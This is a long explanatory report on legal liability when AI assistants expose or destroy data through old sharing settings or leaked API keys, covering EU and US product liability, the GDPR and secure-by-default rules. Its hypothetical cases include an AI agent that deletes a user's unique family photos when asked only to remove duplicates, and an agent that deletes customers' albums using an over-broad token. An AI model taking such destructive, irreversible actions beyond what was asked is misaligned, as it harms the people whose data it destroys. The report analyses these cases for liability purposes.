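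A claimant who blames Copilot for disclosing a salary can get some help from *Garcia* by arguing that the defect is in how the assistant selects files, not in the words of its answer. But *Garcia* concerned a death, which is a very different kind of harm from a disclosed salary.

Section 21 of the Restatement contains a version of the economic loss rule: a claimant can recover financial loss only if it results from harm to a person or to the claimant's property other than the product itself. Steenson gives the Restatement's example of a dentist who receives an anaesthetic machine with the oxygen and nitrous oxide labels reversed. A patient dies, the press reports it, and the dentist loses business. The dentist can recover the lost income because it followed from an injury to a person. There is usually no such injury when a company loses business because an AI assistant leaked its customers'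 data, or when it is billed for computing that someone stole.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would change much of this. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and some other failings. It would cover financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury, which could help both the company with the bill and the employee. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability.

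Under the bill, a firm that deploys someone else's AI system could be liable in place of the developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Leaving an old folder open to all staff is probably neither. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it when the new Congress begins in January.

The SAFE AI Act was at an even earlier stage. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could cover an agent that deletes somebody's data, but would be less useful in the map-key cases, where Gemini did what the thieves asked. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18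 months.

### The EU's new rules

European law is much clearer about software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly includes software, whether installed on a computer or used through the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An assistant that finds a file containing salaries can therefore be a defective product, although the file can't be, because the directive doesn't count information as a product.

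A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A clerk picking the quickest sharing option seems similar. Courts must also consider the product's ability to gain new features, and cybersecurity requirements such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

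Warnings count for less than in American law. A manufacturer can't make an otherwise defective product safe just by listing its dangers, so Microsoft's published advice about oversharing would not be a complete defence.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the software is still within its control and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A cloud vendor nearly always keeps that control. However, releasing a safer version later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

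A court can also order the vendor to disclose relevant documents once the claim is plausible. If the technology makes the defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only need to show that they are likely, which the vendor can then try to disprove. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their rights usually expire ten years after the product went on sale.

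### When and where the rules apply

The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products supplied after 9 December, but a correction changed this to after 8 December. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

The map-key thefts of early 2026 happened before the new rules' start date. But a vendor that adds an AI feature to an old platform after that date may bring the platform under the rules, because the law treats a substantially modified product as new. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An assistant that searches a decade of shared files could meet that test, though vendors will probably argue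 that it is a normal improvement in search.

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm reported the position with fewer than four months left:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law ready | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
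| Early steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were the furthest along of the countries with drafts and aimed to finish in the autumn. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, claimants there generally can't rely on it directly against another private party. Someone in Spain might have to use the existing Spanish law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

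National laws will also differ slightly. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but Finland will continue to exclude this defence. Google would struggle to use it for the map keys anyway, because it could have found the problem by trying one in Gemini.

### Which losses count?

Only individuals can claim, or people and companies that have taken over an individual's rights, such as an insurer that has paid for the damage. The Directive also limits the types of damage:

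| Loss | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner also uses the data for work |
| Disclosed data | Not by itself |
| Unauthorised charges or other purely financial loss | Not by itself |

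The rule for data is stricter than the rule for other property. Damage to a laptop counts even if someone uses it for both work and private life, but the destruction of a spreadsheet used for both doesn't.

Suppose a company in Hungary receives a €20,000 bill after a thief uses its old key to generate videos. The company can't claim because it is not an individual. An owner who ran the business in her own name couldn't claim either, because her loss would be purely financial. The same applies to a hobbyist whose key was stolen.

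An employee whose salary appears in an assistant's answer passes the first test, since she is an individual. But the European Union expressly distinguishes leaks from the destruction of data, and an invasion of privacy alone doesn't create a claim under these rules. She could have a claim if the disclosure caused a medically recognised illness, such as depression that needs treatment, but she would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the disclosure caused her illness. Embarrassment would not be enough. She may have a separate claim for compensation under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law.

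The rules work better for a private user who has lost files. Suppose that, years ago, a man let his online storage service edit and delete anything in his account so that it could rotate his photos. The vendor later adds an AI agent, which inherits that permission. The man asks the agent to remove duplicates, and it destroys 20 years of family pictures. He has no other copy, and a specialist charges €1,200 to recover some of the pictures.

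He is an individual and the photos are unrelated to his work, so the €1,200 counts as a recoverable loss. National law decides whether he can also recover damages for the distress of losing the rest of the photos. He would still have to prove a defect, but the public can reasonably expect an agent not to delete unique photos when asked to remove duplicates. If the vendor could restore everything from a backup at no cost to him, he would probably have no financial loss to claim.

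The vendor can't use its terms to exclude or cap what it owes him. It can argue that he was careless, for instance because he approved a clear list of files to be deleted. If a court reduced his claim by a quarter for that reason, he would receive €900. Old permissions he had no reason to remember should count against him much less.

### When another customer made the mistake

A business customer's mistake has a different effect when it harms somebody else. Suppose a small company runs a photo-album website on a vendor's cloud platform and has given an old token far more permissions than it needs. The vendor's new agent uses the token to delete the albums. A thousand private users each spend €200 restoring their pictures, for a total loss of €200,000.

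Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. So if the agent was defective, the users could recover the full €200,000 from the vendor even if a court thought the company 70% responsible, as they could under joint liability in the United States. The vendor could then try to recover €140,000 from the company, if national law or their contract allowed it. Article 13 also applies if a criminal exploits a security flaw in a defective product.

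The vendor would probably concentrate on two other arguments. It could say the agent was safe and the company's token was the only problem, in which case the vendor would owe nothing under the Directive. It could also say the albums were business data because the company earned money from them. The users would answer that the pictures were private to them, which fits the Directive's aim of protecting individuals, but its text doesn't state whose use of the data counts.

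## What does data protection law require of each side?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employee whose medical details appear in an AI assistant's answer can bring a claim that doesn't depend on a defect or a contract. She usually can't claim under the EU's product liability rules, which don't treat disclosure by itself as damage. The GDPR applies across the EU and in Norway, and the UK has its own version with the same structure. It doesn't help a developer whose only loss is a bill for stolen computing. Regulators can use it against both the employer and its software supplier, even if nobody can prove a loss.

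### Controller and processor

Data protection law places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an employer turns on an AI assistant that can access its files, the employer is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor. Statens It's *DPIA Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a 2026 assessment for the Danish government, treats the agency using Copilot as the controller.

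These roles depend on what each party does, whatever the contract calls them. A processor may choose technical details, such as which servers to use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, reserves the essential decisions for the controller, including which data to use, how long to keep them and who may see them. Under article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by making such decisions becomes a controller for that use. For example, a vendor would become a controller if it trained its own model on an employer's personnel files without instructions.

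Microsoft indexes SharePoint files and doesn't let administrators turn the indexing off, but this probably doesn't count as an essential decision about Copilot, because the employer chose to buy Copilot and can exclude individual sites. A controller can accept a standard service that it had no part in designing, and it is then responsible for accepting it.

Web search is different because Microsoft acts as a controller for Bing and gave Copilot access to it by default, according to the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for Dutch local governments. A question that an employee thinks of as internal can therefore lead to a search for which Microsoft sets its own purposes. Administrators can block these searches, but Copilot's answers may then be less accurate.

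### Being able to open a file isn't enough

In February 2024 an employee of the University of Agder in Norway discovered personal data in open Teams folders. Since August 2018, employees with no need for the documents had been able to find them by searching. The documents concerned about 16,000 people and included national identity numbers, special exam arrangements and a list of refugees from Ukraine. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder*, Norway's data protection regulator fined the university about €12,700 for inadequate security.

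The regulator looked at whether those employees needed to open the folders, even though the software allowed all of them to. The case did not involve an AI assistant, but vendors of assistants usually point out that the user could already open the file. Under the GDPR, that may only mean that the employer was breaking the law before the assistant was added.

### How the articles divide the work

| Article | Employer, as controller | Vendor, as processor |
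|---|---|---|
| 25: design and defaults | Must build in protection and limit access by default | No direct duty |
| 28: contract | Must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and sign a contract | Must follow documented instructions and help with security, breaches and assessments |
| 32: security | Must match its security to the risk | Has the same duty directly |
| 33: breach notice | Must tell the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Must tell the employer without undue delay |
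| 35: impact assessment | Must assess processing that is likely to be high-risk before starting it | Must help, under the contract |
| 82: compensation | Liable for damage from unlawful processing in which it is involved | Liable only if it broke a processor's duty or departed from lawful instructions |

Article 25 is the most relevant to the dispute over old settings. It requires controllers to use, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose, and it expressly applies this to who can access the data. An employer that leaves a sharing option on "everyone in the organisation" may break this rule even though the vendor chose the default. Under EDPB guidance, controllers that buy ready-made software should assess it and switch off functions that have no legal basis.

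Under article 28, much depends on what counts as an instruction. Microsoft's standard data protection terms include configuration among the customer's instructions. So when Copilot shows a salary file to someone whose account can open it, Microsoft can say it followed the employer's instructions.

Google would find it harder to argue that it was following customers' instructions in the case of the old map keys. A customer who published a key to display a map never told Google to give the customer's Gemini files to anyone who copied it. Google could reply that leaving the key unrestricted was the instruction, but the key didn't give access to Gemini when customers made that choice. Google also had its own security duty under article 32 of the GDPR wherever it held personal data for a customer covered by that law. An app's users whose recordings became accessible through such a key could rely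 on that duty, although no regulator is known to have tested the argument.

Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, and a new feature can change the risk. An employer whose folder permissions were barely acceptable when staff had to browse may need stricter ones once an assistant can search the folders. Employers must also review an impact assessment when the risk changes, which is difficult if the vendor adds a feature with little notice.

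If an assistant works as its vendor intended, the vendor may never learn that an answer contained something it shouldn't have, and so may never send the employer a breach notice. The employer then has to discover the breach itself, often through a complaint.

Vendors help with impact assessments. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a template with sample answers, one of which describes Copilot as using content "that our users have permission to access". An organisation that copies this answer still has to check whether those permissions are right.

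### The company that only designs the software

Controllers often can't change the software they use, so recital 78 of the GDPR says that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account when they design products. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. A company that designs software and never handles its customers' data therefore has no obligation under article 25 or article 32.

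Suppose a shop owner uses Lovable's AI app builder to make an order form that stores customers' details with Supabase. Under the GDPR, the shop owner is the controller, with the most duties, and Supabase is the processor. If Lovable's AI writes a database rule that lets anyone read the orders, but Lovable never handles them, Lovable could be the only one of the three without a GDPR duty to protect the data.

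Microsoft and Google can't avoid responsibility this way when they run a service and hold the data. They still benefit from part of the gap, because article 32 covers how securely a processor handles data, while default sharing settings fall mainly under article 25. A regulator could argue that a sufficiently careless default is also a security failure by the processor.

The law puts indirect pressure on designers, because an employer may use only processors that provide sufficient guarantees. A government can refuse to buy a product until the vendor improves it, but the vendor probably won't notice if a shop owner does the same.

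### What the Norwegian regulator found

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, worked with the university NTNU to examine what the GDPR required before the university could use Copilot. Datatilsynet's final report on the project, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), concludes that Copilot makes weaknesses such as poor access control visible and strongly amplifies them.

Datatilsynet illustrates the legal effect with an incident at the University of Oslo, where all staff had access to job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments. The university told the regulator that harm was less likely because employees would have had to search for the documents or find them by chance. Datatilsynet accepts that such arguments usually carry some weight in judging whether a breach affected anyone, but says this is different for an organisation that uses Copilot, because Copilot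 easily finds information in obscure places.

This is unusually direct support for the customer's complaint that an AI feature can change the effect of an old setting, but Datatilsynet concludes from it that the customer has more work to do. It treats access control as a necessary part of security under article 32 and holds the organisation that adopts Copilot responsible for the data Copilot uses. It also says that, in its experience, organisations very commonly store personal data where the wrong people can open it, though it gives no figure.

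NTNU had written one general impact assessment for "M365 Copilot in operation". Datatilsynet found that this didn't satisfy article 35, because Copilot is a tool and the law requires an assessment of each use or group of similar uses. Sorting applications for a master's degree and writing meeting minutes involve different people's data and different risks. Even a task that needs no personal data can involve some, because Copilot may add material from the user's emails and chats.

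But separate assessments are hard to enforce because each employee in effect chooses the purpose by typing a question. Datatilsynet recommends training employees, giving them written rules, and then checking what they do. NTNU, which has about 70,000 users, called it "utopian" to expect them all to follow the rules.

Datatilsynet also said that Microsoft should develop a setting to shut Copilot out of a user's mailbox. NTNU could stop Copilot from using some sources, such as Teams chats, but not the mailbox, where nobody can keep track of what other people have sent. Datatilsynet did not order Microsoft to add the setting, and the project did not examine Microsoft's legal role.

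The university decided its files weren't in good enough order to give everyone Copilot, so it chose to start with selected roles. It also recommended an exit plan in case one of Microsoft's frequent changes made its use of Copilot unlawful.

### What Dutch buyers got Microsoft to change

The Dutch assessments focused more on the vendor. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, examined Copilot with the consultancy Privacy Company. In December 2024, SURF and SLM Rijk, which manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, each reported four high risks. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) attributes them mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency.

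- People who asked for the data Microsoft held about their use of Copilot got incomplete and unintelligible results.
- Copilot could generate false personal information, and users might not notice.
- Microsoft didn't document exactly what it collected about people's use of the service.
- Microsoft could keep those usage data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days. For a long-serving employee, that could be more than ten years.

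The VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reported that SURF had advised schools and universities not to use Copilot for now. SLM Rijk said that government bodies could not yet use it in compliance with the GDPR, though manageable pilots could continue. Microsoft had made no concrete commitments at that point.

By September 2025, Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four high risks. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) found two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data and the storage of usage data for 18 months, which Privacy Company still considered too long. SURF now allowed limited use, with restraint. The low ratings applied only if institutions followed Privacy Company's recommendations, including blocking Bing and monitoring the quality of work made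 with Copilot.

A further reassessment in May 2026 left this advice unchanged. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser (2026) gives Microsoft's view that customers can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR and that its retention period is lawful. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, but he acknowledges that the same two medium risks remained.

Microsoft also added a filter to stop Copilot from judging employees from their workplace messages. NTNU had found that a user could ask Copilot to assess a colleague's behaviour and performance, and Datatilsynet thought such assessments would hardly ever have a legal basis. Microsoft can therefore restrict answers by their content as well as by the user's permissions. Privacy Company wanted customers to be able to adjust or disable the filter, because a filter can also block legitimate answers.

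The Dutch buyers could not fine Microsoft, but they cited their own duties as controllers as a reason not to buy. Microsoft had a large public-sector market to lose. Smaller customers can benefit if Microsoft makes the same changes for everyone.

The four high risks, however, were about Microsoft's handling of data and the accuracy of Copilot's answers. SLM Rijk left customers to deal with overshared files and told government bodies to organise their access management and data properly. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst notes that labelling documents is time-consuming and that most Dutch municipalities don't do it. One recommended measure was to keep Copilot away from accounts with access to HR data. This protects files that only HR staff can open, but not an HR folder opened to everyone by mistake, because every account has access to it.

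### A processor pays the fine

In August 2022 criminals attacked Advanced Computer Software Group, a British company that provides IT services to the National Health Service and other care providers. They got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication. The attack disrupted health services and put the personal information of 79,404 people at risk. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £3.07 million (ICO, *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited*, 2025).

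The ICO's fine on Advanced Computer Software Group was its first on a processor under the UK GDPR. The ICO held Advanced responsible for incomplete MFA on its system, even though the account involved belonged to a customer. According to SteelEye's *Advanced Computer Software Group Fine*, the company had already developed a working MFA system but had not introduced it there, citing a "perception" that customers would be unwilling to use it. An estimated 5% of the personal data in the health and care division's systems lacked MFA protection.

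A processor can't leave out a safeguard because it assumes customers will object. Other vendors may recognise that excuse, since Snowflake also left MFA largely to its customers. If some customers do refuse the safeguard, the vendor at least has evidence of a real difficulty, and it can still protect everyone else.

The decision has limits as a precedent. The ICO had first proposed a fine of £6.09 million, and Advanced accepted the lower sum without appealing, so no tribunal tested the reasoning. The failure was also in Advanced's own systems, whereas a vendor whose assistant correctly follows an employer's careless permissions is in a much stronger position. The fault that made Copilot ignore confidentiality labels in early 2026 is a closer match, because customers had set a rule and Microsoft's software didn't follow it.

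The fine was equivalent to about £39 for each person at risk, but none of it went to them. People who want compensation have to bring their own claims.

### Changes under way

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The package would not change how articles 25, 28, 32 and 82 divide duties. Its changes to article 33 would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator of a breach, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains that they would have to do so only for breaches likely to create a high risk. The Commission also proposed common EU lists of the processing that does and doesn't need an impact assessment under article 35.

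These changes were not yet law. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes the proposal as awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament, with the latest amendments recorded on 27 July 2026. If the higher threshold passes, an employer may no longer have to report that an assistant revealed one person's office phone number or holiday dates. Disclosure of a health record would often still have to be reported. Regulators would receive fewer trivial reports but have less evidence of how often assistants expose personal data.

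The UK's amendments in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 add a duty under article 25 for online services that children are likely to use, but they don't change how controllers and processors divide the work.

### One health record and two possible defendants

Suppose Marta works for a Dutch firm that uses an AI assistant. An HR officer saved a report about her treatment for depression to an internal site that all staff can open. A colleague planning shifts asks the assistant who may be unavailable next month, and the answer mentions Marta's treatment. She spends €800 on counselling, and a court values her distress at €3,200, so her total loss is €4,000.

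Her obvious claim is against the employer. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a link between them, but that the damage needn't reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. The employer can't escape liability just by blaming the HR officer, because in 2024 the Court rejected a similar defence from a German company whose staff had ignored instructions.

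Distress, such as fear or annoyance, can be enough for a claim if the claimant proves it. The Court accepted this in 2025, in a case where a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. Awards may still be small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for the mere loss of control over data taken from Facebook. Disclosing an illness to colleagues is more serious, but Marta may not be awarded €3,200.

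She also needs evidence of what the assistant revealed. Copilot logs users' questions and its answers, with references to the sources, and Marta has a right to see her own data in the log. The log creates another privacy problem because it records a lot about how staff work. Datatilsynet thought the log would probably count as employee monitoring under Norwegian rules, which allow such monitoring only for purposes such as running the network or investigating security breaches.

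Whether Marta can also claim from the vendor depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Whom Marta can claim from | Who bears the €4,000 in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The site was open to all staff, and the assistant followed its permissions | The employer | Employer: €4,000 |
| The site was open to all staff, but the employer had blocked the assistant from using the file, and a software fault bypassed the block | Either one, for the full amount | For example, vendor: €3,000; employer: €1,000 |
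| Only HR could open the file, and a fault in the vendor's security exposed it | The vendor; also the employer, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible | Vendor: €4,000, if the employer proves this |

The first row is the ordinary oversharing case and the least favourable to the employer. Because the vendor followed the employer's instructions, Marta would have to show that it broke some other duty of a processor. She could reasonably argue that an assistant isn't appropriately secure if it reveals medical details without checking whether the user needs them, but no court is known to have accepted this argument.

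In the second row, both parties share responsibility for the same processing, so article 82 makes each liable to Marta for the whole loss. The 75/25 division is an example of what a court might decide. If she sues the vendor, it pays her €4,000 and can recover €1,000 from the employer. If the employer is bankrupt, the vendor may have to bear that €1,000 as well.

If Marta sues the employer instead, the employer can seek €3,000 from the vendor. The vendor may then point to the liability cap in their contract. The cap doesn't bind Marta, but it may limit what the employer recovers, depending on its wording and on national law. An employer that pays very little for the assistant could therefore bear part of the vendor's share.

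## What do secure-by-default rules require?

Secure-by-default rules require the supplier to make the product safe as delivered, and a customer who wants a riskier setting should have to choose it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer has to limit access by default even if its software supplier chose the default. By late 2026, few secure-by-default rules bound cloud services, and most covered new products, although the settings that leak data are usually old.

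### Safe first, looser on request

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* is the best-known statement of the secure-by-default principle. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in 2023 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from 12 other countries. The agencies define a secure-by-default product as one that resists the most common attacks "out of the box", with no extra charge or work for the customer, and compare this protection to the seat belts included in every new car.

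Many vendors instead ship a product with open settings and publish a "hardening guide", a list of steps for making it safer. CISA and its partners object that many customers never find the guide or lack the expertise to follow it, while attackers can read it as a list of weak points. They recommend shipping the product with safe settings and a "loosening guide", which explains which settings a customer may relax and what risk each change adds. Under that approach, a Google key made for a map in 2021 would have worked only for Maps, and a developer who wanted it to work for everything could have removed the restriction after reading about the danger.

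A safe default would have helped the payroll clerk less, because the clerk chose "everyone in the organisation" to save time and might have done so anyway. CISA and its partners also recommend that vendors keep re-evaluating settings against current threats, whether the setting was the default or the customer's choice, and this fits the clerk's case better. The product should then keep alerting administrators to unsafe settings. A vendor following this advice would check old sharing settings before launching an AI search tool. But the guidance is about malicious attackers, and a colleague who asks an assistant about a fair raise isn't one, so it covers the map keys more clearly than the salary file.

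The agencies also tell vendors to put security ahead of compatibility with older systems, even if some customers' services break. They accept that vendors need to consult customers first, and that people may learn to ignore constant alerts. After a breach, vendors often point out that the customer hadn't turned on some protection. The agencies want them to consider turning that protection on by default, at no extra charge. When CISA began a series of alerts about poor design decisions, it similarly wrote that recurring compromises should lead to safer defaults, "not stronger advice to customers".

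None of this is binding, but a claimant in a negligence case could use it as evidence of what a reasonable vendor would have done.

### What became of the American programme

CISA tried to turn the guidance into commitments with its *Secure by Design Pledge*. Companies that sign it promise to work in good faith over the following year towards goals such as wider use of MFA and fewer default passwords. The pledge is voluntary and has no legal force. If a company makes no measurable progress, CISA only encourages it to explain what it tried. The pledge had 367 signers by mid-2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*.

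Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the programme, left the government in April 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had accepted the Trump administration's resignation offer and that the programme's future was in doubt. In November 2026 they launched their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

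Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in which CISA still asks software makers to take ownership of their customers' security. The article points out that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges have achieved less than CISA hoped. It also suggests that vendors are reluctant because "owning security outcomes" sounds like accepting legal liability.

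The government has meanwhile given up some of its power as a buyer. Federal agencies used to need software suppliers to sign a statement about how they developed their products. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that requirement, which it considered burdensome and unproven, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate*.

The most ambitious American proposal was in the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. The administration argued, in a line CISA quoted, that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". It wanted Congress to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and to stop those with market power from escaping that liability by contract. Companies that followed good development practices would have had some protection from claims. Axios' *CISA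 lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described CISA's voluntary guidance as a step towards that law. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, so vendors could still rely on liability caps like those in the AWS and Google contracts.

### Defaults and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already act against some bad defaults. Federal law lets it stop "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and whose benefits don't outweigh the harm. It can also act against deceptive ones. Three of its cases are close to the problem of old files and settings:

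- **FrostWire (2011).** The company made a file-sharing app for Android phones. The FTC alleged that, as soon as someone installed it, the default settings shared photos, videos and documents already on the phone with strangers. The settlement barred defaults of that kind.
- **Facebook (2011).** The FTC alleged that Facebook had changed its site in 2009 so that information users had set as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. The settlement required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings.
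- **ASUS (2016).** The company's routers let people reach a home storage drive over the internet. The FTC alleged that the default option in the set-up menu opened the drive to anyone, without a password. Intruders had accessed more than 12,900 customers' drives. ASUS agreed to 20 years of outside security audits.

The Facebook case is the most useful one for owners of old map keys because Google, like Facebook, changed what an existing choice allowed without asking first. The case is less useful to an employee whose salary appears in a Copilot answer, because Microsoft didn't change the sharing setting.

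All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning in those cases. A court did examine it in the case against D-Link, whose cameras had a built-in username and password of "guest". In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim because it had not identified anyone who had suffered a loss, though he let some deception claims continue. D-Link settled in 2019. A weak default may therefore not be enough for the FTC unless it has harmed someone. The agency also protects consumers, who sometimes include small businesses, so a large company with overshared files is unlikely to get its help.

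### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes secure defaults a legal duty. It covers "products with digital elements", which include ordinary software as well as connected devices. One reason for the law, according to the Council of the European Union (2024), is that users lack the information they need to choose secure products and use them safely.

The main clause, in Annex I (reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*), says manufacturers must supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. The clause doesn't list safe settings, so each manufacturer has to work them out from an assessment of the risks, including those from foreseeable use. Authorities can fine a manufacturer that breaks Annex I's requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its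 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a configuration other than the secure default for a tailor-made product. According to Sorena's *Tailor-made products*, such a product is fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business, under terms both sides explicitly agreed. A bank that commissions its own document system could qualify. Vendors can't use this exception to avoid the rule for everyone, because a shop that clicks "accept" on a standard contract would not qualify.

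Cloud services are harder to classify. The Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The servers behind a phone app can therefore count as part of the app. A service that customers use only through a browser generally falls outside the Act. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires large cloud providers to manage the risks to their own systems, but it has no similar clause about the settings they give customers.

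The Act might cover the parts of Copilot that Microsoft's installed Office programs depend on, but it probably doesn't cover SharePoint in a browser or Gemini's programming interface. A developer who sells a phone app in the EU, however, is a manufacturer and has to make that app secure. If the app contains an unrestricted Google key, the duty could fall on the developer, as Google's customer, instead of Google.

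The Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and inform affected users. This duty extends to products already on the market. Most other duties, including secure defaults, start on 11 December 2027. They will apply to products already on the market by then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Adding an AI feature could count as such a modification if it changes the product's purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements.

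The EU's AI Act adds security duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems and requires organisations that use them to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents aren't necessarily high-risk. An assistant that ranks job applicants will be high-risk, but one that searches office files usually won't be.

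### Britain's ban on shared passwords

The UK's rule is narrower and much easier to check. Since 29 April 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, can't sell them in the UK with the same password, like "admin", on every unit. Each device must either have its own hard-to-guess password or let the owner set one. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

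The rule addresses a weakness that the Mirai malware exploited in 2016, when it took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. An inspector can test for such passwords in minutes, but experts could disagree about whether a sharing menu is secure by default. The law doesn't cover business software or cloud services, and it doesn't require anyone to change the passwords on older devices, such as a camera bought in 2019.

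### Does an unsafe default count as a vulnerability?

Security specialists use two public catalogues to describe flaws. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each specific flaw in a product.

The first catalogue, run by the non-profit organisation MITRE, has an entry for insecure defaults. *CWE-1188* describes a default that an administrator is supposed to change but that is unsafe until they do. According to MITRE, developers often leave products open to make them easy to use, and assume that the administrator can or should change the setting later. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 567 vulnerabilities that refer to this entry.

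Fixing an unsafe default can take only a small change. In 2025, Misskey, a social media program, added an option to stop attackers from bypassing its limit on login attempts, but set it to an unsafe value by default. CIRCL's *CWE-1188* page shows that the developers fixed the flaw by changing that value to "false". Customers could have made the same change, but the developers treated the default as their own mistake.

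Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations that assign CVE numbers should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, particularly if the default causes surprising behaviour or lets an attacker in directly. They may decline to do so if the default is widely known and consistently well documented. They should not count a change made by an authorised user as a vulnerability if the change is well documented or commonly understood. The current version of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026.

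The CVE Program recorded an earlier debate over this rule, in which some participants complained that "insecure" is subjective and feared that vendors would make worse design choices to avoid getting a CVE number. Participants repeatedly suggested an "element of surprise" as a better test, and the current rules include it alongside the original wording.

| Setting | Does it look like a vulnerability under these rules? | Why |
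|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Google map key | Probably yes | It was the default, Google told developers to publish such keys, and access to Gemini came as a surprise |
| Clerk chooses "everyone in the organisation" | Probably no | An authorised user made a choice that most people understand |
| Sharing links that start at "everyone" | Uncertain | The default is unsafe for some files, but Microsoft documents it |
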